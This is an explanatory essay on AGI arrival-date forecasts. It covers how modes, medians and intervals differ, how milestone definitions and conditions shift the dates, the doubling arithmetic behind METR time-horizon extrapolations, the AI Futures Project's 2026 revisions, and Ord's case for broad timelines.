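# AGI arrival dates: ranges, point estimates and how to revise them after one surprising result

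## What a forecast of AGI's arrival date states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do almost everything people do with their minds. Researchers, company heads and forecasting groups have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive, and their forecasts affect how governments, firms and individuals plan. Published dates range from 2027 to well past the middle of the century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology is advancing, and partly because they describe different events, attach different conditions, or summarize the same beliefs differently.

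### A distribution over years

Careful forecasters of AGI give a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date a stated milestone arrives, rather than a single date. A timeline can be drawn as a bar chart with one bar per year, where each bar's height is the probability that the milestone arrives in that year. The bars add up to 100%, minus any probability the forecaster gives to the milestone never arriving. The running total of the bars up to a given year is the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year.

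The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date at which the running total of probability reaches 50%, so the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before it as after it. The mean is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability. The 80% interval runs from the date at which the running total reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%. If the distribution is a symmetrical hump, the mode, median and mean coincide. AI timelines usually rise steeply over the next few years and then trail off over decades, which puts the mode first, the median next and the mean last.

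Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his full probability distribution for AGI's arrival date. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed it in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay that argues for planning for a wide range of dates. The milestone was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050, leaving a 20% chance that the date would fall outside that range.

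Ord also grouped the same distribution by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. The most probable single year falls in the current term, but the most probable term is the next one. So the mode, unlike the median, has the weakness of depending on how long the forecaster's time periods are.

This distribution is useful only for its shape, because Kokotajlo has since replaced it. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he belongs to, moved the medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier. The group moved its dates earlier again, slightly in August and by much more in November.

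Forecasts of AGI rarely give a mean, because it depends heavily on the latest dates in the distribution. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI able to take over a leading company's coding would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. A common rough approximation to the mean weights those dates by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives about 2047, more than fourteen years after the median. Lifland had raised the 90% date from his model's 2062. With 2062 and the other two dates unchanged, the approximation gives 2040, so his judgement about the tail moves the mean by seven years without changing the median. If a forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean has no finite value.

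### Why "confidence interval" is a loose name

Many people call the 80% interval a confidence interval, but in statistics that term means a range estimated from data. The percentage is the share of repeated samples in which the same procedure would produce a range containing the true value. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quoted an example from METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, which estimated that benchmark scores for models from the AI company Anthropic had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

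METR also estimated that Anthropic's overall progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this range was a judgement, and that METR would not be surprised by any value within it. But the newsletter writer Zvi called it a "CI" (confidence interval) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

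A range of dates for AGI is a judgement by one person or group about how likely AGI is to arrive in different years. Statisticians call such a range a credible interval. Nobody can estimate it from repeated samples, because AGI will arrive once or not at all. Outsiders can still test a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Over many forecasts, about 80% of the true answers should fall inside the 80% intervals, but a single hit or miss is weak evidence of how well calibrated the forecaster is.

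### Comparing a mode with a median

Readers of *AI 2027* have mixed these quantities. The scenario, published in April 2025, tells one possible story of rapid AI progress year by year. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a story reaches a wider audience than an abstract argument and feels more real to them. But a story also needs specific dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept 2027 because it was still his mode and changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians.

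When the AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that its forecast had moved later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group objected that the newspapers had compared an old mode, 2027, with new figures of other kinds, including, in one case, Kokotajlo's new median. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years, but measuring from the old mode makes the move look like three and a half. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

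Some of the newspapers' figures were yet another quantity, the date the group's model gives when each of its many uncertain inputs is set to its median. The group's website displayed this date. The group also runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and takes the median of the resulting dates. The two methods can give noticeably different answers because the inputs interact. The forecaster's own estimate may differ from both. Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding, but he moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

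### Which event the date refers to

Two median forecasts are comparable only if they concern the same milestone, and the term "AGI" alone does not specify one. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, defined AGI in terms of a Turing test in which the judges make a serious effort to identify the machine. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined it in terms of performance and cost across occupations. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term with narrower ones, and where "AGI" still appears in its charts, it refers to the last milestone in this table.

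| Milestone | It has arrived when | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Turing test) | a system can pass as human against a rival from the top 5% of people who has access to experts | Samotsvety |
| AGI (occupations) | a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute |
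| Transformative AI | AI could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Ord, for Forethought |
| Automated Coder (AC) | a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
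| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |

The last three form a sequence. An AC writes the software for AI research. A SAR also decides which experiments to run and what to learn from them. A TED-AI does the same for nearly every other field of mental work. One person's medians for these milestones can be years apart. Around the start of 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI. Other groups use different milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for instance, uses the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

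A more fundamental difference is whether a forecast is about what AI can do or what it has done to the world. The AI Futures Project's working test for TED-AI is whether the system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Such a system might exist while most office workers still had their jobs. Ord's transformative AI, by contrast, must already be speeding up science. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists other events that people have in mind when they give a timeline, including the points when humans drop out of AI research and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

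Even a written definition of AGI can leave its boundary unclear. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is obvious from a distance but hard to place from inside the mist. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued the best current systems already qualify. Ord sets a higher bar, but by that article's definition the arrival date has already passed.

The wording of a question can change a forecast even when the event it describes hardly changes. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that outperformed people at every task should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time, so a harder milestone alone cannot explain the 69-year gap. Answers also differed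 depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of arrival by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. A survey median is therefore weaker evidence than its exact year suggests.

### Which conditions the forecaster attaches

Some published dates are conditional on no deliberate slowdown in AI development. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would now assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with, for example, no government intervention to slow it. It admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. The November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

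To turn a forecast of this kind into an unconditional prediction, a reader has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold and what would happen if it didn't. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. If a reader puts the chance of an effective slowdown at 40%, and thinks a slowdown would cut the probability of a SAR by that date to 10%, the overall probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. The reader's median is then later than the forecast's, although nothing about the technology has changed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, as The Indian Express noted, so the condition may not hold.

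The Forecasting Research Institute's dates depend on a different condition. In April and May 2026, it asked a standing panel of AI experts for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. It then asked them to assume that this will happen and to predict the year. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

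A headline that shortens this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The probability of arrival by a given year is the probability of arrival before 2100 multiplied by the probability of arrival by that year if that condition holds. For 2050, this is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The product reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The unconditional median is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution. This is halfway between the 50th percentile (2050) and the 75th (2065), or about 2057 by linear interpolation. The upper end of an 80% interval, the 90th percentile, does not fall within this century because the cumulative probability reaches only 80% by 2100.

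This figure is also approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers, so combining them may not give a result that any panelist believes. Experts who doubt that AGI will come this century may also be the ones who give late dates. A proper calculation would combine each panelist's two answers first and then take the median. The forecast event is also a panel majority's recognition of AGI, which could come later than the capability.

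### The measures behind the dates

METR's time horizon has been the most prominent quantity for forecasters to extrapolate. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests an AI model on the same tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. For example, a model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may need far less time.

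If the horizon doubles every *d* months (its doubling time), it grows over *t* months by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of *d* from 5.5 months to 4, which raises growth over two years from about 21-fold to 64-fold. To get a date, the forecaster must also choose what horizon counts as reaching the milestone. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an AC from three years of human work to one, which brings the date forward by just over six months if the horizon keeps doubling every four months.

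There is little basis for choosing that threshold. METR's research note suggests that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to show how the trend will bend, and favors direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. Even if METR has measured the benchmark correctly, both objections apply to inferring a date from the benchmark trend.

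The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model. Forecasters usually describe its growth in points per year. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to build an AI model) adds a fixed number of points, and better software adds more. The group put the pace in August 2026 at 15 points a year. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, and METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up refers to growth in the AECI.

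## Why the range of dates is wide and leans late

The simplest forecast from a capability trend needs three numbers: the measure's current value, the value that would count as reaching the milestone, and the time the measure takes to double. With METR's time horizon as the measure, one line of arithmetic turns these numbers into a date. Because of the same arithmetic, a forecaster who is unsure of the inputs gets a range that extends much further after the central estimate than before it.

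### From doublings to a date

Call the present horizon *H₀*, the required horizon *H₁* and the doubling time *d*. The milestone arrives after *t* months, when *H₀* × 2^(*t*/*d*) equals *H₁*, and solving for *t* gives:

time to arrival = log₂(*H₁* / *H₀*) × *d*

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. Growth from one hour to 1,024 hours takes ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024. At six months per doubling, that takes five years. Requiring a horizon twice as long adds only one doubling, or six months, whereas a doubling time of a year instead of six months adds five years.

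Suppose ten doublings remain, and a forecaster thinks a pace of one, two or three a year is equally likely. The wait is then 10, 5 or 3.3 years. The paces are evenly spaced, but the slow case arrives five years after the middle one and the fast case only 1.7 years before it. This is because the wait is the number of doublings divided by the pace, so halving the pace adds more time than doubling it saves. The average wait is therefore 6.1 years, although the average pace of two a year gives 5.

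The range also leans late when a forecaster expresses uncertainty about the pace as a factor. If the pace could be half, equal to or double the best guess, the wait is 10, 5 or 2.5 years. The lean would disappear if the uncertainty were symmetrical in the doubling time, say 4, 6 or 8 months. But uncertainty can only be symmetrical in this way when it is modest, because a doubling time can grow without limit but cannot fall below zero.

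### The April 2026 revision, step by step

Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision, published by AI Futures Project, changed two of the three inputs: the doubling time and the 80% horizon he requires for an Automated Coder (AC). The table below shows the formula's results for both versions, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and a current 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, a round figure for illustration.

| | Old inputs | New inputs |
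|---|---|---|
| Required horizon | 3 years (6,000 hours) | 1 year (2,000 hours) |
| Doublings from 1.5 hours | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Doubling time | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Time to arrival | 5.5 years | 3.5 years |

The waiting time falls by about 24 months. Shortening the doubling time first saves 17.9 months, and lowering the requirement then saves another 6.3. In the opposite order, lowering the requirement saves 8.7 months and shortening the doubling time saves 15.6. The lower requirement saves more when it comes first because each doubling it removes would have taken longer. Averaged over the two orders, the shorter doubling time accounts for about 70% of the change and the lower requirement for about 30%.

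Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time because METR's updated measurements showed a faster trend, newer models had stayed on that trend, and the group had re-examined the older data. By contrast, he lowered the requirement because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

His published AC median moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Counted from April 2026, the formula gives autumn 2031 and autumn 2029, which are later than his dates and further apart. The main reason is that doublings do not stay the same length in the group's full model. As AI takes over more of AI research, it speeds up the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. The horizon may also rise faster and faster as effective compute grows.

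If each doubling in the formula takes 10% less time than the one before, the old inputs give 39 months and the new ones 27. The move shrinks from 24 months to about 13 because the later doublings are already short, so removing or shortening them saves less time. Kokotajlo's actual move was between 13 and 24 months. It also reflects evidence that the formula leaves out, such as the annualized revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

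### Which past pace to project

A doubling time depends on which models a forecaster fits the trend to. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found a different doubling time for each of three periods. The right-hand columns below apply the formula to these doubling times, again starting from 1.5 hours. They are for the 50% horizon, but METR reports very similar trends for the 80% horizon.

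| Models released since | Doubling time | Years to a one-year horizon | Years to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 2.5 | 2.9 |

METR's fit since 2023 gives a doubling time with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, so a one-year horizon would take 3.0 to 4.6 years to reach. The choice of period changes the answer by twice as much, and no statistical interval around a single fit includes that uncertainty. The long period has more data but mixes today's models with much older systems trained differently. The short period is more recent but includes few models, so a temporary burst could look like a trend.

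The choice of growth rate matters even within a single year. At the start of 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours. A year of growth at the 2019 pace would take it to 18 hours, and a year at the 2024 pace to 87. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra recounts that in January she started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 because the recent pace was unclear. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was already 12 hours, though its interval ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

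Part of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the test. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The new tasks alone made the trend steeper, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably drew them from a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

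The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some are much easier than others. He re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a model's time horizon can grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. By the figures Lee quotes, the leading models crossed this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 was at 40. A trend fitted from 2023 onward includes those easier gains, so it may overestimate the pace of progress on longer tasks.

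### Trends that speed up or stall

Even a perfectly measured pace may not last. With the April inputs, the wait is 3.5 years if every doubling takes the same time. It falls to 2.2 years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and rises to 5.6 years if each takes 10% more. With 20% changes, the waits are 1.5 and 9.4 years. Slowing down again moves the date much further than speeding up by the same percentage.

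If the trend accelerates so that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and the first takes four months, even an endless series of doublings takes only 40 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) named this among the main weaknesses of forecasting from the time horizon in their August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. People disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, which leads to vastly different dates. They add that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an AC.

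Past data cannot settle whether the curve will bend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that steady doubling fitted the measurements up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which grows like steady doubling at first and then levels off. It had seen no slowdown, and with only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Its tasks also became too easy to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably, so a bend beyond that point would be hard to see. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

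*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast trend will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A company can multiply a small budget quickly, but a budget that is already a large part of the total can grow only about as fast as the total. Even so, the essay says the current rate suggests a median of about three years to AGI.

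Progress could also stall because compute becomes a bottleneck. AI research needs computers to run experiments, so extra researchers, whether human or AI, help little if they are all waiting for the same machines. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view. He still thinks compute could limit progress later, which he says was always the most plausible version of the view. Some improvements to training methods may also appear only in very large training runs, in which case new ideas would achieve less without more compute.

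AI may also do less well on real work than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. A gap of that size is about five doublings in the formula, or 20 months at four months each. Adding 20 months to a forecast could count the gap twice, because a requirement as high as a full year of human work may already allow for the difference between tidy test tasks and real ones. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* allowed for a gap, though he finds a larger one.

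Naam also argues from OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October that progress on real tasks is much slower than the benchmark trend, but the company's figures for longer tasks suggest otherwise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, success on the longer tasks was 10 or 11 percentage points lower than on tasks half as long. A gain of 22 or 23 points therefore equals about two doublings of task length in seven months, which is as fast as the benchmark trend. This is a rough calculation from four estimated percentages, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Still, it suggests that real work lags behind benchmarks more clearly in the length of tasks agents can complete than in how fast that length is growing.

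### Three methods that agree

In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when an AC will arrive, because the required horizon is so uncertain. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

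This measure has a clearer end point. If an AC needs an uplift of 32, the typical figure in the full model, the date moves back by less than four months. The starting uplift is much less certain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. With his other inputs unchanged, starting at 4 puts the date in autumn 2027, and starting at 1.04 puts it in spring 2030. He chose 2 partly because he expects Anthropic's employees to overestimate how much AI helps them.

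The other new method uses the leading AI developer's annualized revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relation, with a discount because they expect revenue growth to slow, and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC.

The methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizon gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecasts were robust, and Kokotajlo slightly narrowed his distribution because of it. How much it should narrow depends on how much the three methods share their errors. If three estimates are equally uncertain and the errors of each pair have correlation *ρ*, the error of their average is √((1 + 2*ρ*)/3) times the error of one alone. That is 58% if the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 82% if *ρ* = 0.5. Averaging hardly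 helps if *ρ* = 0.8, because the error is still 93% of that of a single estimate.

The correlation is probably high. Each method is used only to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires, and the same model then projects when a company will have that much. If effective compute grew a quarter more slowly than the model projects, all three waiting times would lengthen by roughly a third and the dates would still agree. The evidence also overlaps, because a better coding model scores higher on METR's tasks, speeds up the engineers who use it and increases its maker's revenue.

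The same three people also chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while doing so, but admitted that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift inputs. One reader of the post objected that, however much AI speeds up engineers, a company still needs them if the AI needs a person for even a small part of the job. This objection applies to more than one method, and the group's model handles it by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every important coding task. The agreement is some evidence against a large mistake in any one threshold, but it is little evidence about the pace of progress or about that assumption, so it can support only about as much narrowing as Kokotajlo's, which was slight.

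### Adjusting for mistakes in the model

All the uncertainty discussed so far concerns inputs that a forecaster can name and vary, but the model may also be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. In August the group corrected two such mistakes. The model had left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI after finding a better method, so it overestimated the chance of very fast progress after the AC. It had also treated present-day progress as if humans were producing it without AI's help. That approximation is increasingly false and would have put the AC too early.

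Forecasters adjust a model's output by hand to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He did so to allow for unknown problems in general, and for the possibility that AI's judgement and trustworthiness will improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold it back. He also had some reasons to expect an earlier date, including higher investment in data centres than the model assumed, but they didn't outweigh these concerns. Lowering the second figure by about ten percentage points roughly doubled the probability of an arrival after January 2035, and the date by which he gives a 90% chance moved from a little after 2035 to 2050.

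Lifland lengthened his forecast too, and he had a past case to go on. An earlier model had given December 2028 as the median for a slightly stronger milestone than the AC, while his own median was 2030, and by August he thought 2030 looked closer to right. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He again allowed for a shortage of training data as well. Lifland and colleagues published these dates for the AC, which assume no deliberate slowdown:

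| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' early dates are within five months of each other, but their late dates are forty years apart. They largely agreed on how soon an AC could arrive but disagreed on how likely a long delay was. Lifland's median is two and a half years after his 10% date, and his 90% date is more than forty years after his median.

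A model's dates will be too early if it leaves out a necessary step and too late if it leaves out something that speeds up progress, so an adjustment for unknown mistakes could go either way. The group's November revision moved its dates earlier by years, so by the forecasters' own later judgement, the August adjustments had gone in the wrong direction. When forecasters don't know which way the model errs, it is safer to widen the range at both ends. If the median is only a few years away, most of the extra width still falls on the late side because the early end has little room to move.

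### How the wording of a question moves the answer

The wording of survey questions also widens the range, independently of the technology. In the research group AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AI being able to do every task and the median date for it being able to do every occupation were 69 years apart. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037, so wording affected the early end of the forecast much less.

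Respondents also tended to give later forecasts when asked for the probability of AGI by a given year than when asked for the year by which AGI would reach a given probability. Someone with one consistent probability distribution over arrival dates would give matching answers to both questions, so the difference suggests that many respondents form their numbers when they hear the question. The median of the combined answers therefore depends partly on how many people received each version.

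## Whether to publish a range or a date

In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after he wrote, or roughly 2029 to 2126. The essay covers both what to believe and what to tell other people. These can differ, because a forecaster may hold a broad distribution but publish only its median.

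### Three premises for broad timelines

Ord starts from the fact that informed people disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Part of that gap comes from the different milestones, but Ord also shows 2023 forecasts by Erdil, Kokotajlo and Cotra for a single event, AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart even though their distributions overlapped a good deal. By March 2026 the disagreement had narrowed, as Kokotajlo's dates had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

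The second premise is that nobody in this disagreement can safely dismiss the others. A forecaster who gives a narrow range must think a peer is very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, but Ord points out that this happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.

Two forecasters who disagree should each expect to be right half the time if they are equally well informed and equally good at weighing what they know. Experts on AI differ in both respects, so some of them can reasonably trust themselves more than a rival. But a moderate difference in trust still leaves a wide range. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by 2032, and a rival puts the chance at 30%. If she trusts her own view three times as much as his, the combined probability is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%, or 75%. The chance of a later arrival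 rises from 10% to 25%. To keep it under 12%, she would have to give his view a weight of no more than about 3%.

The experts also influence each other, so their forecasts are not fully independent. AI Futures Project's history of its own forecasts records several examples. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. Lifland moved his own from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, he thinks partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In 2021, when his median was 2060, Lifland had discounted early dates from people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted people who already expected AGI soon.

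This dependence makes agreement between forecasters less informative. If five people who talk every week all say 2030, their forecasts may tell us little more than one would, and the true date could easily fall outside the spread of their views. Dependence is a reason to publish a wider range, though unequal knowledge can justify a narrower one.

If all forecasters average their figures with everyone else's before publishing them, a reader who averages the published figures will count the same opinions several times. For this reason, one commenter on Ord's essay usually states probabilities close to the ones they held before deferring to anybody.

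Ord's third premise is that even individual experts are unsure when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo is well known for his early dates, but in March his 80% interval extended past 2050. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

This premise has held up less well than the other two. By August 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder (AC) was little more than three years long. The AC is an easier milestone than Ord's and the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but the interval is still narrow for an informed person. Lifland used the same model, and his interval extended to 2070. So the case for a broad range now depends more on disagreement between experts than on each expert's own doubt. Someone could accept all three premises and have a median of 2030 or of 2050, because the argument concerns only the width of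 the range.

### Planning for every credible date

Ord argues that planners have to prepare for every date that experts find credible. They can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until AGI is very close, when only crude responses will be possible. Ord expects many ministers who hear that transformative AI could be 3 years away or 100 to conclude that any plan is as good as another, and to assume whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts find that credible too.

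A planner who considers the whole range must still decide how to divide effort across it. Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from insuring against early arrival to betting on it.

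If transformative AI arrives in 2035, it will come in the US presidential term after next. Different companies may lead the industry, China may have a strong chip industry of its own, and voters may want much stricter rules. Ord concludes that people who take such dates seriously should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. They should also avoid claims that would discredit them if AI came late, and some of them should start projects that take years to produce results, such as new research fields or organisations.

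His example is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

A commenter agreed with much of this but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. They gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance of happening within two and a half years and 50% within five. They also argued that work aimed at early arrival achieves more, because early arrival is more dangerous and because less will have changed by then, which makes the work easier to target. They added that this work usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work designed for a late arrival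 is less useful if AI comes early.

The probabilities matter a great deal to this dispute. Suppose one project pays off only if AI arrives within five years, and another only if it arrives later. At Ord's 20%, the first has to achieve four times as much as the second to be equally worthwhile. At the commenter's 50%, it has to achieve only the same amount. The two estimates differ partly because they refer to different milestones, and full automation of AI research would probably come before Ord's transformative AI. If the first project also does some good when AI arrives late, it needs to achieve less after an early arrival to match the second.

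Another reader doubted that focusing on early arrival does little harm if AI comes late, arguing that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility of early AGI to justify pushing the technology forward. Ord accepts part of the case for early work. He says that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes present work more valuable, in some cases by enough to outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

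A planner needs the probability that AGI will arrive before a given project pays off. A single date or an 80% interval gives that probability only if the project pays off on one of the published dates. A forecaster can supply it by publishing the probability that AGI will arrive by each of several years.

### The case for naming a date

A precise forecast is easier to check. Anyone will be able to see in January 2031 whether AGI arrived by the end of 2030, but few people alive today will see the end of a range that runs to 2126. A forecaster who names a date or a short range also can't claim success if AGI arrives at some other time.

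Lifland said on AXRP that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives other people something to disagree with and build on, even if it is unlikely to be exactly right. Critics found faults in the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. Lifland credited two of them, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with points that led him to see problems in the model or change it. Corrections to the model were one reason his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. The critics needed the model's details, not just the year in the title, to find those faults. A forecaster who publishes a full distribution and the reasoning behind it invites the same scrutiny.

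A date also gets people's attention, and Lifland thinks *AI 2027* persuaded many readers that AGI could come soon. He was disappointed that few of them wrote good alternative scenarios, which the team had hoped for.

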